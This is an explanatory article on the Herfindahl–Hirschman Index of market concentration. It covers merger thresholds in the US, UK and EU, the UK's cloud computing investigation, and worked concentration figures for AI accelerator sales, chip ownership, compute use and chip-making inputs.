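# The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index applied to AI chip, cloud and foundation-model markets

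## How the index works and how competition authorities use it

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration, the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in the market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to 0. Competition authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union use the index mainly as a first filter, to decide which markets and mergers to examine more closely. Economists now also compute it for the markets that supply artificial intelligence, and their results cover most of the scale. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

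The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, in a book on foreign trade. Orris Herfindahl arrived at nearly the same measure in a 1950 doctoral thesis on the American steel industry. Hirschman took the square root of the sum of the squared shares and Herfindahl did not, so the modern index is Herfindahl's version. In 1964, Hirschman stated in print that he had devised the index first.

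### The formula and a worked example

For a market of *n* firms with percentage shares *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

In an invented market for rented AI computing, firm A has 40% of sales, B has 35% and C has 5%. The data source reports the remaining 20% only as "other". This share is called the residual, and most real market data contain one. The three named firms contribute 1,600 + 1,225 + 25 = 2,850 to the index. If the residual consists of hundreds of tiny suppliers, their squared shares add almost nothing and the index stays at about 2,850. If it is a single firm, it adds 20² = 400 and the index is 3,250. The true value lies between these two figures. The range is narrower if the source names every firm with 5% or more. No hidden firm can then be larger than C, so the residual can add at most 4 × 25 = 100 and the index cannot exceed 2,950.

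Squaring market shares gives large firms more weight in the index than their share of sales. Firm A has 40% of the market but accounts for 56% of the index's 2,850 points. An error of one percentage point in A's share therefore changes the index by about 80 points, compared with about 10 for the same error in C's share.

An index of 2,850 is hard to picture, so economists often convert the HHI into an effective number of firms by dividing 10,000 by it. As Akimitsu notes, this interpretation dates to Morris Adelman in 1969. An index of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal firms, and the invented market has an effective number of between 3.1 and 3.5. The index can rise because there are fewer firms or because their sizes are more unequal. It equals 10,000/*n*, where *n* is the number of firms, plus the sum of each share's squared distance from the average share. If the residual is counted as one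 firm, the invented market has four firms with an average share of 25%. The number of firms contributes 2,500 to the index, and the inequality of their shares contributes 750.

If B buys C, their separate squares, 1,225 and 25, are replaced by 40² = 1,600, so the HHI rises by 350. In general, the change in HHI is twice the product of the two shares, since (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. The change does not depend on the residual, so it is exact even when the level is known only as a range. Here the index goes from between 2,850 and 3,250 to between 3,200 and 3,600.

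### The thresholds and their legal force

| Guidance | Level of HHI | Change in HHI | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2010 | Above 2,500 after the merger | Above 200 | Agencies presume the merger likely to increase market power |
| US, 2023 | Above 1,800 after the merger | Above 100 | Agencies presume the merger may substantially lessen competition |
| UK, market investigations | Above 1,000; above 2,000 | Not used | "Concentrated"; "highly concentrated" |
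| EU, 2004 | Below 1,000; 1,000 to 2,000; above 2,000 | Any; below 250; below 150 | Commission unlikely to object |
| EU, draft of April 2026 | Below 1,000; 1,000 to 2,000; any level if the combined share is below 50% | Any; below 250; below 150 | Commission unlikely to object |

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice use the index when they decide whether to investigate a deal and sue. The index doesn't affect whether firms must report the deal in the first place. That depends mostly on the deal's value, with a floor of $133.9 million in 2026, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) confirms that the filing rules contain no market-share test. The 2023 guidelines made it much easier for the agencies to presume that a merger is harmful. For example, if two of six equal firms merge, the index ends at about 2,220, which triggers the presumption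 under the 2023 guidelines but counted as only moderately concentrated, with no presumption, under the 2010 ones. The agencies also presume harm if the merged firm would have more than 30% of the market and the index would rise by more than 100. The merger of B and C meets all of these tests, under both the 2010 and 2023 guidelines.

The agencies had already used the 1,800 threshold from 1982 until 2010. Critics nonetheless called the new thresholds very low, according to the law firm Vedder, and it was doubtful that the guidelines would survive because an all-Democratic FTC had approved them. But in February 2025 the FTC's Republican chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff that the guidelines would remain the framework for merger review, and the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division did the same. Ferguson left room for later revision. As of July 2026, Chambers described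 the guidelines as still shaping merger review.

The merger guidelines do not bind the courts. To stop a merger, the agencies must persuade a judge, and the presumption gets its legal force from case law, especially the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Philadelphia National Bank*. Once the government has shown the shares and the rise in concentration, the merging firms can respond with evidence that, for example, new suppliers could enter easily or the shares overstate the target's strength. If that evidence rebuts the presumption, the government must prove harm with other evidence.

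The British levels of 1,000 and 2,000 apply to a different procedure, the market investigation. In it, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examines a whole market when no merger is proposed, as it did with cloud computing, so there is no change in HHI to compute. Crossing 2,000 has no legal effect, but it gives the CMA a label for the market and a reason to look at other evidence.

Unlike the American thresholds, the EU ones are safe harbours. The European Commission is unlikely to object to a merger below them, and it must make its case against a merger above them without relying on a presumption. The merger of B and C falls outside the safe harbour, which means only that the Commission would examine it.

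The Commission published draft merger guidelines in April 2026 and adopted new guidelines on 7 December 2026. They will apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, Anadolu Agency's *AB, küresel rekabette daha güçlü şirketler için birleşme kriterlerini yeniledi* reported, and the 2004 levels apply until then. The draft kept the figures of 1,000, 2,000, 250 and 150, as a comparison by the law firm Reed Smith shows. Its main change was that, in highly concentrated markets, an increase in the index below 150 would qualify a merger for the safe harbour only if the merged firm's share was also below 50%. This is a smaller change than it looks, because the 2004 guidelines already withheld the safe harbour where one of the merging firms had half the market or more.

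The final text probably keeps the draft's HHI levels, but this is less certain because neither Anadolu's report nor Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust Ue* gives any HHI figures. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expected no major adjustments to the draft, but listed the HHI thresholds among the few points that merited further work. Whatever the levels are, they constrain the Commission more than the American guidelines constrain a US court, since Baker McKenzie notes that the Commission must justify any departure from its own guidelines.

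### Drawing the market

An authority has to define the relevant market before it can calculate a share such as A's 40%, because each share is a fraction of that market. The relevant market is the set of products, and the geographic area, within which customers can realistically switch between suppliers.

The standard tool for drawing it is the hypothetical monopolist test. For the merger of B and C it runs like this:

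1. Start with a narrow candidate market that contains the merging firms' products. Here that is rented AI computing in one country.
2. Imagine that a single firm controlled all of it.
3. Ask whether this firm could profitably impose a lasting price rise of about 5 to 10%, with the prices of everything outside the candidate market unchanged.
4. Compare the sales it would lose with the extra margin on the sales it would keep. The break-even loss is the price rise divided by the sum of the price rise and the existing margin. With a 5% rise and a margin of 45%, that is 5/50, or 10% of sales.
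5. If customers would take away less than 10%, the price rise pays and the candidate is a relevant market. If they would take away more, the candidate is too narrow. Add the closest substitute, perhaps servers that customers buy and run themselves, and go back to step 2.
6. Do the same for geography, adding neighbouring areas until the price rise would pay.

The outcome can settle a case. Suppose customers would take 15% of sales elsewhere, so the market expands to include self-run servers. Suppose also that these servers have the same total sales as rented computing and come from many small makers. Every existing share halves, so its square falls to a quarter. The index before the merger drops from 2,850–3,250 to roughly 710–810, and the increase caused by the merger drops from 350 to 87.5. The merger no longer meets any of the American tests, all of which it met before, and it falls within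 the EU's safe harbour.

Authorities rarely have the data to run the test with this precision, so they rely on customer surveys, internal company documents and past episodes of switching. If the firms already charge a monopoly price, customers will be close to leaving, a further rise will look unprofitable, and the test will define the market too broadly. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about the wrapping material. The test also has no obvious starting point where the price is zero, as it is for the free versions of many AI models. An authority can then consider a fall in quality instead of a price rise. The Commission's revised notice on market definition, the first revision since 1997, allows for this. Irish Legal News' *European Commission adopts revised Market Definition Notice* links the revision to the spread of digital markets.

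Research on the wider economy shows how much measured concentration depends on where the market's boundary is drawn. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021), who found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Benkard and colleagues (2026) defined narrow product markets of the kind used in antitrust cases and found that the median index fell between 1994 and 2019.

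### Concentration and market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level. The HHI does not measure it, but theory gives some reason to expect the two to be linked. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model, firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to produce. The industry's average profit margin, weighted by market share, then equals the HHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If that elasticity is 2, the invented market has an average margin of about 14 to 16%.

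The same model shows the problem with inferring market power from the index. Shares and margins both depend on underlying factors, such as the firms' costs. Suppose A finds a cheaper way to run its data centres, cuts its prices and takes five percentage points of market share from B. The index rises by 100 even though customers are better off.

Three 2019 papers in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* caution against inferring market power from concentration alone. Carl Shapiro argues that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power. A broad national figure may match no market in which firms actually compete, and even in a well-drawn market a rise may mean that efficient firms have won customers, so it matters why concentration rose. Chad Syverson argues that even the direction of the relationship between concentration and market power is uncertain. When customers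 can switch more easily, sales move to the cheapest producers, so fiercer competition can increase concentration. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton criticize a type of research, common in the mid-twentieth century, that compared concentration and profits across industries and treated concentration as the cause of profits. Both depend on demand, costs and entry, so the correlation cannot identify a cause, and they recommend detailed studies of single industries instead.

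Authorities largely accept this. According to Slaughter and May's *New EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), the Commission's 2026 draft treats market shares only as "useful first indicators". Officials would also consider profit margins, how strongly customers and rivals respond to prices, and barriers to competition. A firm with a small share, or none, can still count as an important competitor if its research is promising.

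The best reason to keep numerical thresholds is that a merger is a special case. When B buys C, it gets C's customers without having offered them anything better, so the objection about efficient firms applies much less to the change in HHI than to the level. Under EU guidance, as legalblog.ie's *Guidelines on Mergers [EU]* summarises it, the change is also the more useful of the two. In 2022, Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston similarly found good grounds for screening mergers by the change in HHI and little support for screening them by the level.

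The other arguments for the presumption are practical. Authorities have little time (the first US waiting period is normally 30 days), and the merging firms know far more than officials do about their own costs and plans. A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of producing that evidence on the firms and helps companies predict which deals will meet resistance. Shapiro defended the presumption in a 2018 article with the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, so it is possible to doubt concentration as a measure and still support thresholds in merger control. The drawback is that some harmless mergers will be challenged or never proposed, and a lower threshold will increase their number.

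This defence applies only to mergers. Most HHI figures people quote for AI markets do not concern a merger. They give only the level of the index, to which the 2019 objections apply in full.

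## Cloud computing: the UK investigation and its disputed figures

The CMA's HHI figures for cloud computing also give only the level of the index. Cloud computing means renting computing power and software over the internet instead of owning the machines. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on it in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, according to the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the summary of its final decision. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft are the largest suppliers, with Google a distant third. Companies that develop large AI models generally rent their computing power from suppliers like these.

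Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published its *Cloud services market study final report* on 5 October 2023 and referred the sector to the CMA for a full investigation the same day. The CMA published its provisional findings on 28 January 2025 and its final decision on 31 July 2025, according to the timetable on its *Cloud services market investigation* page. The HHI figures come from the CMA's provisional report, *Cloud Infrastructure Services* (2025).

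### Where the CMA drew the boundary

The industry divides its products into layers. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented processing, storage and networking. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds tools for building and running software on that infrastructure. Software as a service (SaaS) is the finished application. AWS, Microsoft and Google told the CMA that the boundaries between these layers are unclear, and AWS added that customers do not choose products by layer.

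The CMA asked large customers whether they would switch between IaaS and PaaS. Most said the two were not substitutes, or that they would not switch even where it was technically possible. One customer built its own tools on IaaS because PaaS cost more, didn't offer enough scale and tied it more tightly to the supplier. A handful saw PaaS as an alternative for particular workloads, and only a few thought most workloads could move easily.

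The CMA also reasoned through the hypothetical monopolist test. If one firm controlled all IaaS and raised its price, a customer might switch to PaaS from an independent software company. But that company rents IaaS to run its product, so its costs would rise and it would probably pass the increase on. The monopolist would also keep earning money from the infrastructure it rented to the software company. The price rise would therefore probably be profitable, which makes IaaS a market of its own. This is a good argument, but the CMA did not estimate how many customers would leave. It accepted that the boundary between IaaS and PaaS was blurred and also calculated shares for the two layers combined, but gave those less weight.

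PaaS is a much looser grouping of hundreds of products, including databases and analytics tools, many of which cannot replace one another. The CMA kept them together because the problems it was investigating affected them in similar ways. That is reasonable for an inquiry, but it makes the index less informative, because a database company and an analytics company count as rivals even if no customer would choose between them.

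SaaS was easier to exclude, since almost all the customers said it did not replace PaaS. The CMA defined the geographic market as the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA). Customers use data centres abroad, but many care where their data is stored, and none named the Chinese supplier Alibaba as a suitable alternative. Parisi, a competition scholar, argued that the evidence supported a wider market. The CMA replied that the Dutch and French studies he cited had not defined a global market. The CMA's revenue data covered only UK customers, so its HHI covers a smaller area than the market it defined.

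### AWS's objection: the missing on-premises servers

AWS objected most strongly to the exclusion of on-premises computing (servers that customers own and run themselves), the choice in the inquiry that could change the result most. In its response to the provisional report, AWS (2025) said about 70% of IT workloads run on customers' premises. If those workloads were included in the market, each cloud supplier's share would fall to 30% of its previous value and the square of that share to 9%. An HHI of 3,000 would fall to 270, plus whatever the makers of on-premises equipment added.

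*Economic response to the CMA's Competitive Landscape Working Paper* (2024), by AWS's economic consultants Charles River Associates, provided the evidence for including on-premises computing. It relied mainly on surveys. In one, 65% of the organisations that had moved work away from a large public cloud in the past year had moved it to their own servers; in another, 30% had. Other surveys found that between 24% and 36% of cloud customers had brought some work back in-house or planned to.

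The CMA gave these surveys little weight because they counted everyone who had moved, whatever the reason, whereas the test concerns customers who would move because of a price rise. Some firms had tried a workload in the cloud and found it unsuitable there. A customer that moved one small job also counted as much as one that moved everything. The 30% was a share of those who had ever switched supplier. Of all the IaaS and PaaS users in that survey, only 7.5% had switched to their own servers.

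Even AWS's highest figure does not establish that customers' own servers belong in the same market as cloud services, because it measures where departing customers would go, not how many would leave. Suppose a 5% price rise drove away 5% of sales, with 65% of those sales going to customers' own servers and the rest to rival clouds. The hypothetical monopolist also controls the rival clouds, so it would lose only 3.25% of its sales, far less than the break-even loss of 10% at a 45% margin.

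The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, so cloud prices may already be above the competitive level. Some of the moves back to customers' own servers would then be a response to high prices and would exaggerate how closely cloud and on-premises computing compete, an error known as the cellophane fallacy. The CMA was probably right to leave on-premises computing out, though its evidence was mostly what customers told it. Charles River Associates fairly complained that the CMA's working paper contained no estimate of where customers would go.

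### The HHI figures and the weight of "other"

The CMA collected revenue figures from 11 suppliers, including AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. It bought estimates for the rest of the market from two research firms, IDC and Synergy. The CMA's *Appendix D* sets out how it combined them. The two sources covered about 70 IaaS firms, and the CMA removed those that did not fit its definition. They covered about 281 PaaS firms, too many to check one by one, so the CMA averaged the two sources' totals for much of the remaining market.

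The CMA published market shares only as ranges, to protect confidential data. It published HHI figures only as minimums for 2020 to 2023 as a whole. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published ranges, with all shares adding up to 100%.

| | IaaS | PaaS | IaaS and PaaS combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2023 | 40–50% | 20–30% | 30–40% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | 30–40% | 20–30% | 30–40% |
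| Google, 2023 | 5–10% | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| IBM and Oracle, each, 2023 | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Other, 2023 | 5–10% | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| CMA's HHI, 2020–2023 | Above 3,000 | Above 1,900 | Above 2,000 |
| Points from "other" if squared as one firm | 25–100 | 900–1,600 | 400–900 |
| HHI with nothing added for "other" | 2,650–4,125 | 950–1,900 | 1,840–2,850 |

The CMA acknowledged that its HHI figures were too high because it had treated a group of "other" suppliers as a single firm. This hardly matters in IaaS, where the index is well over the CMA's upper threshold of 2,000 even without the group's contribution. In 2020 the group had a 10–20% share and added at most 400 points, so the index was still above 2,600. In 2023 it added at most 100 points, which leaves the index above 2,900.

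The PaaS figure is much weaker. Squaring the whole residual as one firm would add between 900 and 1,600 points, possibly more than all the named suppliers together. The index would then be at least 2,300 in every year, and "greater than 1,900" would be a strange way to describe that. Most likely, the CMA squared a smaller group, perhaps only the suppliers that its sources had already combined. Either way, the named firms account for between 950 and 1,900 points. Google was the third-largest supplier, so no unnamed firm can have had more than 10%, and the true total cannot exceed about 2,200. It would pass 2,000 only if AWS and Microsoft were both near the top of their ranges and a few firms almost as big as Google made up much of the residual, which is unlikely with hundreds of suppliers in the data.

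The CMA's July 2025 summary contains no HHI, but it lowers AWS's reported share of PaaS. In January the CMA had put that share at 20–30% in every year since 2020. In July it reported a stable 10–20% over the same period. With AWS at no more than 20%, Microsoft at no more than 30% and no other provider above 10%, the PaaS HHI cannot be higher than 1,800. The January figure of more than 1,900 is therefore out of date and is not the CMA's final view.

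The July summary put AWS and Microsoft each at 30–40% of IaaS in 2024. Those ranges are compatible with any HHI from about 1,800 to 3,400, so they neither confirm nor refute the earlier figure. AWS's share may have fallen only a percentage point or two, from just above 40% to just below. The CMA called IaaS "highly concentrated" and PaaS "concentrated", which fits the figures once the residual is excluded.

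### The argument about the trend

AWS's consultants calculated their own HHI and reported that it was falling in IaaS, PaaS and the two combined, with the largest drop in 2023. The public version of their paper omits the values. The CMA replied that a one-year decline after five years of overall stability was not necessarily a trend, and that even AWS's figures indicated a market that was at least concentrated. It also trusted its own data more because its revenue figures came directly from suppliers, whereas AWS's calculation relied on a research firm's estimates.

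Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose AWS has 45% of IaaS and Microsoft has 35%, and AWS then loses five points to Microsoft. The two firms' contribution to the index falls from 3,250 to 3,200 because their shares are more equal. Their combined share is still 80%, and a customer who wants a third choice is no better off. Something similar has been happening in the UK, where the CMA found that Microsoft had gained IaaS share since 2020 and AWS had lost it.

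The CMA used shares of supply as its main indicator of concentration and gave the HHI a supporting role, citing the grouping of small firms in the data. The HHI is calculated from the same shares, so the grouping affects both measures, but a table of shares at least shows the small firms' combined share. In its response to the provisional report, the International Center for Law and Economics objected to both measures, calling them "at best, a starting point for analysis", which echoes Shapiro's point about efficient firms. The CMA's final decision also relied on profits, barriers to entry and the difficulty of switching cloud supplier, which fewer than 1% of customers do each year.

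To judge whether the market was likely to change, the CMA also measured new business and capacity, the latter by data-centre power in megawatts. Microsoft had the largest share of capacity in the UK and EEA in 2023, with 40–50%, ahead of AWS with 30–40% and Google with 10–20%. These shares are slightly too high because the total includes only the suppliers that the CMA had asked for data. AWS responded that its share was below 20%, both in the UK and worldwide, whereas the CMA put its worldwide share at 40–50%. As in the dispute over on-premises servers, the gap comes mostly from the denominator, because AWS divided its capacity by outside estimates of total data-centre power.

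In 2023 AWS won 40–50% of the growth in UK IaaS revenue and Microsoft 30–40%, about the same as their existing shares. Growth divided this way barely changes market shares, and this is the best evidence for the CMA's view that the concentration would last. Google, however, won 10–20% of the growth with only 5–10% of the market, so it was slowly catching up.

Shares of revenue from new customers were quite different, with Microsoft taking 60–70% in 2023 and AWS only 10–20%. The CMA counted customers as new in the year when they first spent more than $100, so one that spent $200 one year and $10 million the next counted as an existing customer in the second year. When the CMA raised the threshold to $10,000, AWS had won more new customers than Microsoft or Google. This reversal lends some support to Charles River Associates' argument that suppliers compete for workloads, not customers.

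### The worldwide figure of 1,410

Synergy's worldwide data give a much lower HHI, about 1,410. This is the sum of the squared 2025 market shares of Amazon (29%), Microsoft (20%) and Google (13%), or 841 + 400 + 169, and it omits the remaining 38% of the market. The closest UK equivalent, the CMA's figure for IaaS and PaaS combined, was above 2,000.

Some of the difference arises because the two sources measure different markets. The worldwide data include China, where Alibaba does most of its business, whereas UK customers hardly consider Alibaba. Synergy's total also covers hosted private clouds, which a supplier runs for a single customer and which the CMA excluded. Including China and hosted private clouds tends to lower the worldwide index.

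The rest of the difference comes from method. No firm in the remaining 38% is larger than Google, so that group adds at most about 480 points to the worldwide index, for a total of at most about 1,890. Counting the group as one firm would add 1,444 points, and the resulting index of about 2,850 would wrongly make the world market look highly concentrated. The fairest comparison leaves this group out of both indices, which gives 1,410 for the world in 2025 and 1,840–2,850 for the UK in 2023. On that basis, the UK is more concentrated by about 400 to 1,400 points.

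Amazon has also drawn attention to national differences. In October 2024 it submitted economic evidence to the Australian competition authority that described cloud services in Australia as unconcentrated, even when on-premises computing was excluded.

### Rented AI chips

AI models run mostly on accelerators, chips designed for their calculations. The CMA placed IaaS based on accelerators in a separate market from IaaS based on ordinary processors. One model developer told the CMA that it had used ordinary processors until its models became too complex for them. Customers with ordinary workloads did not want to pay for much more expensive chips. Accelerators had also remained scarce while ordinary computing had spare capacity, which suggested that suppliers could not easily convert ordinary capacity into accelerator capacity.

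Some cloud suppliers disagreed with parts of this. One submitted that ordinary processors could also train and run AI models, although its internal documents on AI investment covered only accelerators. Another argued that AI developers have much the same needs as other high-performance computing customers, such as those running fluid simulations. That would be a reason to widen the accelerator market beyond AI, but not to merge it with ordinary computing.

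AWS was more concerned that the market was portrayed as static. It argued that AI had accelerated entry and expansion, citing Tesla and the French AI company Mistral, which were reportedly building their own data centres. In July the CMA replied that only a few customers, mainly AI developers, rented accelerators, and that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services. It expected AI to matter more in future.

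The case for a separate market is strong, but some suppliers could not split out their accelerator revenue, so the IaaS shares include part of it. The CMA understood the amount to be small. If so, the HHI of more than 3,000 almost entirely reflects ordinary computing and is not a suitable measure of concentration in the computing that AI developers buy.

### What the CMA did in 2026

In its July 2025 decision, the CMA's inquiry group found that concentration and barriers to entry gave AWS and Microsoft significant market power. It also found harm from obstacles to switching and from Microsoft's licensing terms, which made Microsoft software more expensive to run on rival clouds. The group recommended that the CMA's Board prioritise investigating whether the two firms had strategic market status (SMS) in cloud services, a legal designation that would allow the CMA to impose rules on how they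 do business.

On 31 March 2026, the Board instead announced an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software, to begin in May, and none into cloud services (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). The investigation would let it deal with the licensing terms, on which it had seen no material progress. For the other problems, it relied on voluntary steps by the two companies. Both agreed to let UK customers move their data out free of charge for at least 180 days when they switch supplier, and to cut the fees for moving data between clouds that a customer uses side by side. They will also connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

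The law firm Macfarlanes called the decision not to investigate cloud services a surprise and asked whether the CMA was making too little use of its new powers. Another firm, Steptoe, thought the decision brought some closure to a process that had begun in 2022. But the CMA thought customers still needed more help managing applications across several clouds, and its Board planned to review progress after six months.

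None of these measures is meant to reduce the HHI directly, and in January 2025 the CMA had already said it was inclined not to pursue structural remedies. The index may not be a good way to tell whether the measures work. A customer who can switch providers cheaply can negotiate a better price from AWS and stay, which would improve competition without changing any market share.

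## AI chips and computing capacity

The CMA's cloud figures mostly cover ordinary computing, so concentration in AI computing has to be measured from data on the chips themselves. The HHI depends heavily on whether the shares are of chips sold, chips owned or capacity used. The values below are calculated from published shares, mostly from *AI Chip Sales* and its companion databases by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

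| What the shares measure | Largest firm | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators sold, on Akimitsu's figure | Nvidia, 86% | 7,396–7,592 |
| Accelerators sold, including in-house chips, by computing power | Nvidia, about 60% | About 4,100–4,400 |
| Accelerators owned | Google, about 25% | About 1,240–1,380 |
| Capacity used, all users | OpenAI, about 11% | About 330–970 |
| Capacity used, five leading AI developers only | OpenAI, about 28% | About 2,220 |

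### Chips sold

Akimitsu reports that Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators but does not calculate the index, because he has only the leading firm's share. The other firms' shares would change the result little, since Nvidia alone contributes 86² = 7,396 points and the remaining 14% can add at most 14² = 196.

Akimitsu takes the 86% share from analyst estimates and does not say whether they count revenue, chips or computing power, or whether they include the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI includes these chips (Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), along with those of AMD and Huawei. It adds them up in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an Nvidia H100. A TPUv7's peak rate is about 2.3 times that of an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100s.

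Nvidia has just over 60% of the total on this basis, and Google and Amazon have most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's January data. A 60% share contributes 3,600 to the index. The index would be 4,000 if the other four designers split the remainder equally, and 5,200 if Google had all of it.

Ownership data narrow the range. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounts for 8 to 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which would be about 1 million H100-equivalents. The other 4 million must be nearly all TPUs, or 20% of the world total. If Nvidia has 60% and Amazon, AMD and Huawei divide the remaining 20%, the index is about 4,100 to 4,400. Nvidia's share is somewhat above 60%, so the index is probably a little higher.

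Part of the gap between 86% and 60% may come from the unit of measurement. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products at $111 billion for the nine months to October 2025. Google paid about $12–13 billion for TPUs in all of 2025. Nvidia was therefore about nine times as large as Google by spending, but its chips account for only about three times as much of the world's computing power. Nvidia looks larger by revenue partly because its chips are expensive. It earns a gross margin of about 75% on its GPUs, whereas the Google figure is what Google pays Broadcom, the supplier that oversees TPU production.

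### Whether in-house chips belong in the market

If Nvidia raised its prices by 5 to 10%, Google could fill more of its data centres with TPUs. Smaller AI companies could rent TPUs from Google's cloud, as Anthropic does, though they could not buy them before 2026. Both responses would limit what Nvidia could charge, which is a reason to count in-house chips in the HHI.

The main reason to exclude TPUs from the market is that they have been hard to get, and customers cannot switch to a chip that is sold out. Google still buys Nvidia chips in large quantities, which one industry analyst cited by Epoch attributes to a shortage of TPUs.

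The European Commission has used a narrower market, discrete GPUs for data centres, which excludes TPUs. Discrete GPUs are graphics processors that are separate from a computer's main processor. SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns on multinational companies, concludes from two Commission merger reviews that Nvidia has long had more than 80 to 90% of this market. Even an 80% share gives an index of at least 6,400.

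A reasonable compromise is to count in-house chips only to the extent that outsiders can rent or buy them. Google says about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business. Excluding half of Google's TPUs raises Nvidia's share to about 67% and the index to between 4,700 and 5,100. The share of TPUs that counts is likely to grow, because Broadcom planned to start selling them directly to customers such as Anthropic in 2026. Under all of these definitions, the index is more than twice the US threshold of 1,800.

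### Chips owned

The buyers of these chips are much less concentrated than the sellers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google's share was about 25%, so the other four together had about 46%. If those four were the same size, the five firms would contribute about 1,150 to the index. If the 46% were divided as unevenly as possible, with no firm larger than Google, the five would contribute about 1,690.

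According to Epoch's estimates, as reported in an article on longform.social, Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. These are roughly 17.5%, 12.5%, 11% and 5% of the 20 million total. With Google's 25%, the five firms contribute about 1,240 points to the HHI, half of them from Google. The article ranks Oracle fifth, so no firm in the remaining 29% should have more than about 5%. The remaining firms can therefore add at most about 140 points, for a maximum total of about 1,380. They include SpaceX's AI business, specialised cloud companies and all Chinese owners, whom Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups in one category.

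These figures are rough, because most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. Its estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. If Google's true share were 20%, and the other owners kept their relative sizes, the five firms would contribute about 1,100 points to the HHI instead of 1,240. If Google's share were 30%, they would contribute about 1,440.

Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents also introduces error because the unit doesn't account for differences in memory, bandwidth and software, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If the performance of TPUs relative to other chips were 20% lower in practice than their specifications imply, Google's share would fall to about 22% and the index by roughly 100 points. The data also leave out chips smuggled into China and the small numbers of chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves. None of these problems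 is likely to push the index above 1,800.

A more basic objection is that chip owners do not all compete with one another. Meta has about 11% of the world's capacity but no cloud business, so AI developers cannot rent computing power from it. Meta itself rents extra capacity from Google and others. An index of ownership is useful for describing who controls the hardware, but it gives little information about customers' choice of suppliers.

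### Capacity used

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI's ownership data count rented chips as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates chip use separately for five developers. Its median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

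The index for the use of computing capacity depends mostly on which users are counted as the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, which gives about 16 million H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2025. The five developers used less than 40% of this capacity and contribute only about 330 to the index. The rest goes to smaller AI developers, the systems that select posts and advertisements on social media, and many other uses. Even if the rest were divided among users as large as OpenAI, the index would stay below 1,000. But if only the five developers are counted, the same estimates give an index of about 2,220.

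The broad denominator suits questions about who bids for scarce chips, because an advertising system and a chatbot can run on the same hardware. The narrow one suits questions about who can train the most advanced models, but leaves out every Chinese developer. Both rely on Epoch's estimates, which are uncertain. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, so Google DeepMind may well have used more than OpenAI. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also omit the chips cloud companies use to sell access to their models, which Epoch thinks would add roughly 25% to each.

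The use of computing capacity can become more concentrated while ownership stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceXAI. Applying this deal to the figures for the end of 2025 would raise the five-developer index by about 140 points and leave the ownership index unchanged.

Much larger changes are possible. Epoch gives what it calls a naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and expand a third faster each year than the world total. Their combined share would reach about 80% within five years. If the two companies were equal in size, their contribution to the index would rise from 200 to 3,200.

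### Inputs to the chips

Akimitsu also calculates the index for several inputs to AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a working accelerator, scores 8,100, because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of it. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, score 10,000, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker.

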